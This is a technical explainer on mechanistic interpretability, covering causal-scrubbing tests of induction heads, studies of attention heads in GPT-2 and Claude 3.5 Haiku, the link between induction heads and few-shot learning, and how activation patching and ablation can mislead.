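The first refinement added a route by which a token's identity could reach the induction heads. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, and that part of their output is a fixed transformation of the current token. An induction head can therefore read "urs" from their outputs as well as from the embedding. The researchers let these outputs through but took the attention weights from another text, so the first-layer heads could pass tokens on but could not adjust their attention to the sentence. The query score rose from 51% to 76%.

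The second refinement let the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, so the heads could match a longer stretch of text. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" come before "ley", and matching both is better evidence of a repeat than matching "urs" alone. No smaller set of positions captured nearly as much of the effect.

The third refinement dealt with L0H2, L0H5 and, to a lesser extent, L0H1, which attend to other copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, L0H2 attends to every earlier "Democratic". Attention weights taken from another text direct this attention to the wrong positions. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head unrestricted, the combined score reached 91%.

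But an unrestricted head can pass on anything, so this version of the hypothesis says less about what the induction heads use. The fourth refinement restored most of the detail. In the first layer, each position contains only its own token's embedding, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. The researchers split the output of each of the three heads into two parts:

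output = (output if the head attended only to the current token) + (remainder)

They kept the first part, took the rest from another text, and restricted the previous-token head again. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%, so almost everything useful that the query received from the three heads was the identity of a recent token. The combined score fell to 86%, mainly because they had restricted the previous-token head, which feeds the key.

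L0H0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips from "ve" back to "I". In the fifth refinement, the researchers used a few simple rules to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and swapped L0H0's attention only between positions of the same type. This raised the combined score from 86% in version 4 to 89% in version 5. The researchers have quoted both figures as their main result.

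### Is a higher score better?

A hypothesis that everything in the model matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis rules out. Version 4 scores 5 points lower than version 3 but is a better explanation, because it specifies what the three heads contribute.

Redwood Research found the same trade-off in a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The researchers made one claim about which heads feed the output and two more about what those heads depend on. Testing the first claim with each of the other two separately gave scores of 88% and 84%, while testing all three together gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail.

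Apart from version 5's rule about typical positions, the hypotheses, including version 4, specify which tokens the heads use and how the information reaches them, but not what the heads compute from it. A head that matches exact tokens and one that matches similar tokens could both score 86%.

### The same heads on all text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test induction heads in a model with the same architecture, where L1H5 and L1H6 were again the induction heads and L0H0 was the previous-token head. They used every token in 100,000 passages, not only those where induction tends to help. They also scored the absolute change in loss at each token, not the change in average loss.

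On this harder test, the standard account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers added the routes through first-layer heads, and to 55.2% when they let the queries and keys use three positions.

They then looked at individual tokens where their hypothesis still failed. One passage mentions the Newport Folk Festival and later repeats "Newport". The original model predicts "Folk" by induction, but the next word is "Jazz". With the unexplained inputs to L1H5 removed, the model was worse at induction and so did better on "Jazz", but it was worse at predicting that words like "Newport" would recur.

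The researchers proposed that L1H5 also does something simpler, which they call *parroting*. Whatever the current token is, the head attends to earlier tokens of a kind that often recurs and makes the model more likely to predict them again. To test this, they compared two subsets of the text. Their hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained where induction was helpful, and 54% where an uncommon token had already appeared.

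In the standard account, the key at "ley" carries the identity of the token before it. For the head to parrot "ley", the key must also carry the identity of "ley" itself, which the account leaves out. Adding this input to the keys of L1H5 raised the proportion explained from 55.2% to 73.5%.

L1H5 also kept attending to certain proper nouns, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", regardless of context. A similar general preference for names might explain some of the failures for L10H7. Nobody has shown that L10H7 has this preference, but the L1H5 result makes it more plausible, because testing the missing input improved the explanation of L1H5.

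### Wrong or incomplete?

The standard account is wrong about these heads if it means that only the three inputs it names are important. One of the Redwood researchers later commented that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". The evidence is more favorable to the weaker claim that these inputs are the core of the mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a former Redwood researcher, suggests that the two-head circuit is probably the best description that allows only one path for each input. But the essay leaves open whether the account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

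When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept only the embedding of the current token in the head's query, they explained 48.7% of the effect. When they kept everything in the query that depended on the current token alone, including what came through the first-layer heads, they explained 72.6%. So nearly half of the shortfall arose because the account left out some of the routes by which information about the current token reaches the query. Most of the rest presumably comes from earlier tokens, which the account doesn't mention as an input to the query.

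The claim that the query reads the current token is therefore incomplete, and the claim that the query comes only from the embedding is false in this model. The standard account leaves out more about the key, which carries information about several preceding tokens and, at least in L1H5, about the token itself.

After the standard account of induction heads first failed, each refinement added a specific missing input, and restoring that input recovered more of the effect. This is a good reason to think the original account was a simplified version of the right mechanism, not a different mechanism that happened to produce similar attention. For L10H7, by contrast, the researchers could improve their predictions of the head's attention after the first failure but couldn't say what the perpendicular part of the query represented.

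The 35% doesn't mean the account describes about a third of the mechanism, though. One Redwood researcher admitted they had been wrong to think these scores had a clear meaning, and called the explanations "partially correct".

### What induction heads match on

Later research supports several of the refinements. Saanum (2025) studied the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where a token appeared several times, followed by different tokens. Some induction heads preferred the first successor and others the most recent one. Some also used the token before the repeated one to choose between successors, as a head that matches a longer stretch of text would.

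*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that a two-layer transformer without MLPs can find every earlier occurrence of the last k symbols if it has k heads in its first layer. Three first-layer heads would therefore be enough to match the three positions in Redwood's second refinement. This result concerns what a transformer can represent, so trained models may do the matching differently.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the inputs of L5H8, an induction head in a model with MLPs. Its key came 53% through one previous-token head and 35% through another, and setting both to zero cut L5H8's induction score from 0.70 to 0.01. The standard account's claim about the key therefore held up well, except that the key depended on two previous-token heads instead of one. The query came 51% through the first MLP and 18% through a first-layer attention head, so again the raw embedding was not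 its main source.

In the same study, the researchers tested the standard account by setting the weights of four heads by hand so that the query read the current token, the key read the previous token, and the value read the token to copy. Before any training, these heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. The mechanism in the standard account is therefore enough to produce induction, though trained heads often use more than it requires.

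In masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, the embedding can't supply the query because every hidden position starts with the same embedding. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that induction heads in six such models rely on first-layer heads that attend to a neighbouring token. The first-layer heads supply both the query at the hidden position and the key at the position to copy from. That combination contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other combination contributed less than 2.4.

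Some heads copy more than single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy the next token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, and finds a few in each model that seem to do both. To identify these heads, the researchers patched a head's output into an unrelated text. If this made the next token of a copied word more likely, the head was copying something. If it also made the token after that more likely, the head was probably copying the whole word.

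The simple circuit does appear when the task requires nothing else. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained small transformers only to find a match and copy what followed it. When the loss dropped, first-layer heads became previous-token heads and second-layer heads became induction heads. Models with a single layer failed. The researchers conclude that the circuit strictly follows the standard structure, but they base this on attention patterns and per-head scores, which also looked right in the model where causal scrubbing recovered 35%.

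The standard account is still the usual introduction to induction heads. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says that an induction head typically relies on a previous-token head for its key. This describes the key's main source reasonably well, but readers can easily mistake it for a complete explanation of any head that behaves like an induction head. *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports that in GPT-2 Small, the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 are among the top 10% of heads on both of the behavioural measures that define induction heads. Yet in the sentences about Mary and John, these heads copy a name to a position where there is no repeated sequence to continue.

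## What do tests of other attention heads show?

Researchers knew what induction heads do before they tested how the heads do it. They know less about most other attention heads, so they look at texts on which a head attends strongly and take something those texts have in common as a description of the head. Changing the text is often enough to show that the description is wrong.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports several such cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper shares its name with a tool that Anthropic built for browsing a head's attention patterns across many texts. The tool can also divide an attention score among pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key.

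### Years and places

Claude's tokeniser splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". One head in an early layer attends from the second token back to the first. In the examples, it seemed to do this for any such year. The feature pairs supported this, since a feature for the three digits in the query matched a feature for "1" in the key. The researchers then put different years into one fixed sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that hadn't shown up in the attention patterns or the feature pairs. They don't explain the cut-off, which might fall elsewhere in another sentence.

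A head in the middle layers was harder to understand. It attended mostly between places, along with some people and teams, so it seemed to link things that belong together. In one example, though, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is best known for. The researchers then wrote their own sentences and found that the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who didn't play for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

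They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and described them all as cities in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen 20% of the time.

The head's weights help explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, that similarity falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is +0.01. So the foreign city probably gets the most attention because the other cities' scores are low, not because its own score is high. Luger and colleagues call this *same-set suppression*. They think it is only part of what the head does, since many natural examples don't clearly fit.

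In one natural example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which looked like noise. In the feature pairs, an Ivory Coast feature in the query matched a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". So the later head was again attending between two places that don't belong together, a mismatch that isn't visible from the tokens.

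To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27.

The median, 0.27, is a better baseline than the starting value of 0.87. A typical replacement would have caused most of the fall, so the evidence for same-set suppression is the smaller gap between 0.27 and 0.08. The researchers presumably noticed this example because the attention was so strong, which would make the starting value unusually high.

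### Changing the prompt and changing an activation

All of these tests changed the text and let the model recompute everything. Such tests are causal and have the advantage that every activation is one the model really produces, but they change many things at once. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" changes the query in every way that the model represents the two names differently, and any of those differences could have lowered the attention.

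Swapping the country separates the query from the key, because Claude attends only to earlier tokens. The word "a" comes before the country, so the residual stream at "a" is identical in all versions of the text. The fall in attention must therefore come from the country's own position, mainly through its query.

For the same reason, the swap couldn't test whether the Zambian features at "a" matter. Luger and colleagues inferred their role from the feature pairs and from what the earlier head writes. A direct test, which they don't report, would keep the text unchanged, delete the Zambian features from the key at "a" for this head alone, and check whether attention from "Ivory" falls. Their account of the key is plausible, but it rests on the same kind of evidence as the account of L10H7's query did before the projection.

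### How narrow datasets mislead

An earlier Anthropic study described the head that joins the two parts of a year as helping to measure the width of a line of text. It does this by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the line breaks, years and words formed separate clusters. So we could learn almost nothing about what the query reads in a year from a correct description of what it reads at a line break.

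Narrow datasets can also make one behaviour look like several. Wang and colleagues called L10H7 and L11H10 *negative name movers*, after their effect in the sentences about Mary and John. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that attend like induction heads on repeated sequences but lower the logit of the token they attend to. McDougall and colleagues called these *anti-induction heads* and suspected that both behaviours were copy suppression. In a repeated sequence, induction heads predict the next token, and a copy-suppressing head could suppress that prediction just as it suppresses a predicted name.

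To check, the researchers scored heads from several families of models on how much each head's direct output lowered the logit of the right name, and on how much it lowered the logit of the right token in a repeated random sequence. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads with positive scores on both, including L10H7. A researcher who had studied only the sentences about people might have concluded that L10H7 uses something specific to names or grammar, which random tokens don't have.

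This comparison is correlational and measures what the heads write. It makes a separate mechanism for each task unlikely, but two heads could both suppress predicted tokens and still find them in different ways. The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from the detailed work on L10H7 across ordinary text, although part of the head's query is still unexplained.

It is sometimes unclear whether a head has one behaviour or many. Earlier work had found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that picks out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. But the texts where it was most active included no multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key matrix mapped many of them close together. Luger and colleagues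 guess that this is a single general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't state the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

### Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

In *few-shot learning*, a prompt gives a model several examples of a task and then a new case. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads, or a looser version that matches similar tokens, might be responsible for most learning of this general kind.

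The researchers' main evidence was that induction heads form early in training, during the same short period in which models become much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the improvement. For large models, the researchers rated the evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement as "Medium, Correlational" and warned that it could be confounded.

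*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified an alternative to induction heads, namely heads whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. To find these *function-vector heads*, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace a head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. In the model GPT-J, the most important of these heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. But on repeated random tokens, some of them didn't attend like induction heads, a difference that the few-shot prompts alone couldn't have shown.

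*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

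The researchers then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, which seemed to support the older account. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

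The first ablation was a causal test, but it suggested the wrong cause. It showed that some of the removed heads mattered, without showing that they mattered because they perform induction. Leaving the overlapping heads intact came closer to testing whether induction was the reason, although it can't show which function matters in a head that has both.

The comparison also slightly favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by their attention pattern on random tokens. The result isn't circular, because they used different tasks for selection and evaluation, but we would expect heads that affect some few-shot tasks to matter in others too.

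Much of the disagreement with the earlier work came from the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than its accuracy on few-shot tasks. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. The results also depend on the model's design. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied models that reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same ones repeatedly. Removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in these models than in an ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important.

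Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to develop, as Yin and Steinhardt speculated. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and they saw no head change in the other direction. This evidence is again correlational, and testing the hypothesis requires intervening on training.

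In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the text, so training did little to reward induction. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect over the first 5,000 steps, so the drop was due to which tokens were ignored.

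On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital city, the altered model scored 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some prompts happened to contain the right answer among the examples, so the normal model could copy it. Without those prompts, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model. These results are good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads, because the altered model still had one strong head with the induction attention pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model.

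*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested the opposite intervention by adding short repeated sequences to the training text. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance didn't consistently improve, which also weakens the link between the two. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the damage was greatest in models trained only on natural text. Yin and Steinhardt also found such damage before they spared the overlapping heads. A head's induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on it.

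Induction heads remain important for exact copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that removing heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

### From where heads attend to what they write

In the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the sceptics that an explanation can be *plausible*, meaning it makes sense to people, without being *faithful* to what the model does. Kadem and Zheng's review describes how the field settled on using attention maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

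Researchers still commonly used attention patterns to find important heads. A *retrieval head*, for example, finds a relevant passage in a long text. The usual detector looks for heads that attend to the passage and checks whether the token they attend to is the one the model outputs. This works if the model copies its answer from the passage. But if the text connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki", the detector would miss a head that attended to "Eiffel Tower" and wrote the unembedding direction of "Yuki".

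Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what each head writes. For an earlier token j and a correct answer y,

contribution = a_j × (r_j·u_y)

where a_j is the attention weight on j, r_j is what the head would write if it attended only to j, and u_y is the unembedding vector of y. A head's score is its total contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from an equal length of other text.

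The researchers tested the detector by replacing the queries of its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B with average queries. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they chose the heads with the best older detector, it fell only to 0.292. When they used a version of their own method based only on attention weights, it fell to 0.148. So about half of the improvement over the older detector came from comparing the passage with other text, and the rest from scoring the output.

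The new score doesn't have this advantage in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the queries of the top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.369 when the new score ranked the heads and 0.118 when the attention-only version did. The new score would be good at finding heads like L10H7, whose output points along an unembedding direction, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to the passage, so it would leave the question about the query open.

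### A pattern that predicts a rule but doesn't produce it

In all these cases, a correlation suggested a mechanism, and further tests changed that explanation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a correlation can be useful even if it suggests the wrong mechanism.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after the opening bracket it pairs with. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly with either rule. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((())(", which satisfy only the counting rule. Some models had learned the counting rule and others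 the nesting rule.

The researchers tried to use a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it had learned. A badly nested string has positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Some heads separated these positions from the rest, giving every position in one group more attention than any position in the other. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

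It would be natural to conclude that these heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The result depended on the type of head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to the positions that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads became worse at applying the rule, as one would expect.
- *Sign-matching heads* attend to those positions only if the string as a whole ends with too many closing brackets. Models with these heads became *better* at applying the rule.

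The sign-matching heads therefore suppressed the rule that their presence predicted. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same result. Sign-matching heads were also by far the more common type, as 81% of the models with a pattern of this kind had only sign-matching heads. The researchers suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

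A repeat of the study used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Again, an attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new ones. But this time, removing the pattern made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues defend such correlations because they consider predicting behaviour on new inputs worthwhile in itself. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing a gene. If users can tell from an attention pattern that a model will fail on a certain kind of input, they can avoid that input whether or not the pattern causes the failure.

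This is a good defence of using correlation to forecast behaviour. It doesn't support claims about what a head reads or does, and the researchers don't use it that way. Someone who deleted the sign-matching heads to stop a model from applying the nesting rule would get the opposite result. The forecasts also relied on hundreds of similar models whose behaviour on the new strings was already known, which the researchers acknowledge may not be possible for real-world models.

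Li and colleagues' results also raise a problem for ablation, which can make attention patterns seem unimportant if it is run only on familiar strings. Spreading the attention evenly had large effects on new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

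## Can the causal test itself mislead?

A false hypothesis can pass a causal test, and a true one can fail. Spreading attention evenly in the bracket-classifying transformers barely changed how they handled familiar strings, but it changed their answers on new ones, so anyone who tested only familiar strings would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A mistaken failure would matter a lot for L10H7, because one poor score was the main reason for rejecting the hypothesis about its query.

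### How part of a layer can work when the whole does nothing

Activation patching can copy a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch a direction v (a vector of length 1) from text B into text A, the experimenter changes A's activation h_A to

h_A + (v·h_B − v·h_A)v

Patching along a direction v sets the component of input A's activation along v to its value on input B and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can make the model behave as if A had some property of B even if the model normally makes no use of v. A successful patch is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represents the property along v.

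They start with a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that the output ignores it. The value h₂ is *dormant*: the output would respond to it, but it is zero for every input. Here is what happens when an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

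| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, each separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row points equally along h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along it only because h₁ differs, but adding a multiple of the direction raises h₁ and h₂ by the same amount. So h₂ goes from 0 to 2, a value it never has in a normal run, and the output rises by 4 even though h₃, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. Patching h₁ and h₂ separately has no effect because h₂ is also zero in the other run.

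Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the repeated name's position, and the name movers use it to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found it contributed little. Its 3,072 hidden neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are disconnected from its output.

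The researchers looked for a position signal with *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the intended change in output. They then patched between sentences that introduced the names in opposite orders and measured the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that the patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name led on average.

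| Patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction that the search found | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect what follows | 14% | 128% |

For the residual stream, "what follows" means the name movers' queries. In the MLP, most of the patch's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, as in the toy network. In the residual stream, deleting the corresponding component made little difference. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore reflects the layer's position in the model rather than anything the layer learned to compute.

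### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the result as a fact about how the network's representations are arranged.

They argue that the test for an illusion also flags good directions as illusory. In the toy network, the part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this vector, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, leaving only 20% of the effect.

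But that figure comes from using the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their point, but it removes the counterexample. Even with rescaling, the test is still unreliable in the toy network, because the supposedly illusory direction passes too. With a single output, only one direction can affect the result, and patching along it always works.

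Their more fundamental objection is that the toy network has no preferred set of axes. Suppose we describe its hidden layer with these three perpendicular directions:

- (1, 1, 0) varies with the input and affects the output.
- (1, −1, 2) varies with the input but is disconnected.
- (1, −1, −1) affects the output but is dormant.

On these axes, (1, 1, 0) carries the signal, and the h₃ direction is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two ways at once and that both descriptions are valid.

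Makelov and colleagues also make this point about the toy network. They reply that in GPT-2, such a change of axes would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. Whether the direction in the MLP is an illusion therefore depends on whether an MLP is a meaningful unit of analysis. They think it is, since many studies have found that different components have different functions.

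The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The patch in the MLP removed 47% of the lead but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of its lead disappears but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally supply this signal, so a component is important if patching it removes half of the lead, even if that doesn't change the answer. This seems right for the sentences about Mary and John, where the lead is large at the start.

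Makelov and colleagues reported similar patches for facts, such as one that made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that the search fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it could have found a direction that merely produces the desired answer. This is a good objection to the experiment on facts, but it doesn't apply to the sentences about names, where Makelov and colleagues tested each direction on new names and sentence templates.

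There is less disagreement about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues reproduced the weak result in the MLP and the strong one in the residual stream, and they agree that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. They would still count a well-supported case of a dormant pathway as an interesting discovery about the model. But a patch that works through such a pathway is a false positive for someone who wants to know what a component normally reads.

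### How often do patches use hidden pathways?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but certain unusual activations could trigger them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

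They then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches on this task relied mainly on those pathways. A search that rewards only the right output will therefore find a shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism if the shortcut is easier to use.

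In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is only weak support for Wu and colleagues, because the check rarely detects unusual combinations of individually normal activations. On the planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the cases where individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues themselves expected fewer illusions, so the low rate is little evidence about patches inside an MLP.

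One unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, did give cause for concern. The researchers searched for patches that would change whether a verb was singular or plural, excluding the most obvious directions. About 30% of the patches that still succeeded relied on neurons outside their normal range. They call these patches only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right one.

One remedy, tested on GPT-2 Small, penalises the search for producing unusual activations in later layers. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied on the easily detected pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the patch still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. But when the search was also barred from using the model's natural signal, nearly all of the remaining successes were still false.

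The results on L10H7 are less likely to have this problem because McDougall and colleagues took their directions from the unembedding matrix instead of searching for directions that produced the desired effect.

### When an edit produces an unnatural activation

Dormant pathways are one example of a broader problem. Interventions often create vectors the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius r, centred at the origin, that contains all natural activations. One text gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate from the first text with the second coordinate from the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre.

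Researchers found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing an activation with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. Results from these methods can still be valid. A change that lies entirely in dimensions the next weight matrix ignores doesn't affect claims about that matrix's output. A single head's query ignores most of the residual stream's dimensions, so much of an edit can be irrelevant to it.

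Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which a change is not harmless. Its input is a vector (a, b, c, d), and it has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

If the three add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A. The natural inputs from class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those from class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is inactive for all four inputs.

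The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). If we add it to the first input from class B, we get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network's output switches to class A. The patch appears to have worked, but only unit 3 is active, so the network reached its answer in a way it never does on natural inputs.

The same network can also produce a false negative. The average of the two inputs from class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), keeps everything they have in common, but its total is zero, so the network no longer assigns it to class A. Mean ablation carries the same risk because the average it inserts may not resemble the activation on any actual text.

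Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts a value that misleads later components, either because they respond as if the text were a different one or because the value conflicts with everything else they receive. To estimate how much damage spoofing causes, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. Because this constant also contains no information about the text, any further damage from another replacement must come from spoofing.

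On the sentences about two people, for the median head or MLP, replacing the activation with the best constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation, and 11% as much as setting the activation to zero. So for a typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the misleading replacement rather than the missing information. The chess model that Kshirsagar tested is an extreme case, since replacing activations with zeros nearly destroyed its play while replacing them with other uninformative vectors did no harm.

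Liu and Chen found that measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones doesn't work well as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded legitimately, perhaps because the planted pathways allowed a small change to alter the decision. A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal range and check whether the patch still worked. This distinguished the two kinds of patches well when individual neurons had left that range, but often failed when only their combination was unusual.

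### Could damage explain the 25%?

Keeping only the unembedding directions in L10H7's query recovered 25% of the head's effect. The projected vectors are unnatural, because no residual stream consists of a single direction. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore argue that the projection broke the head.

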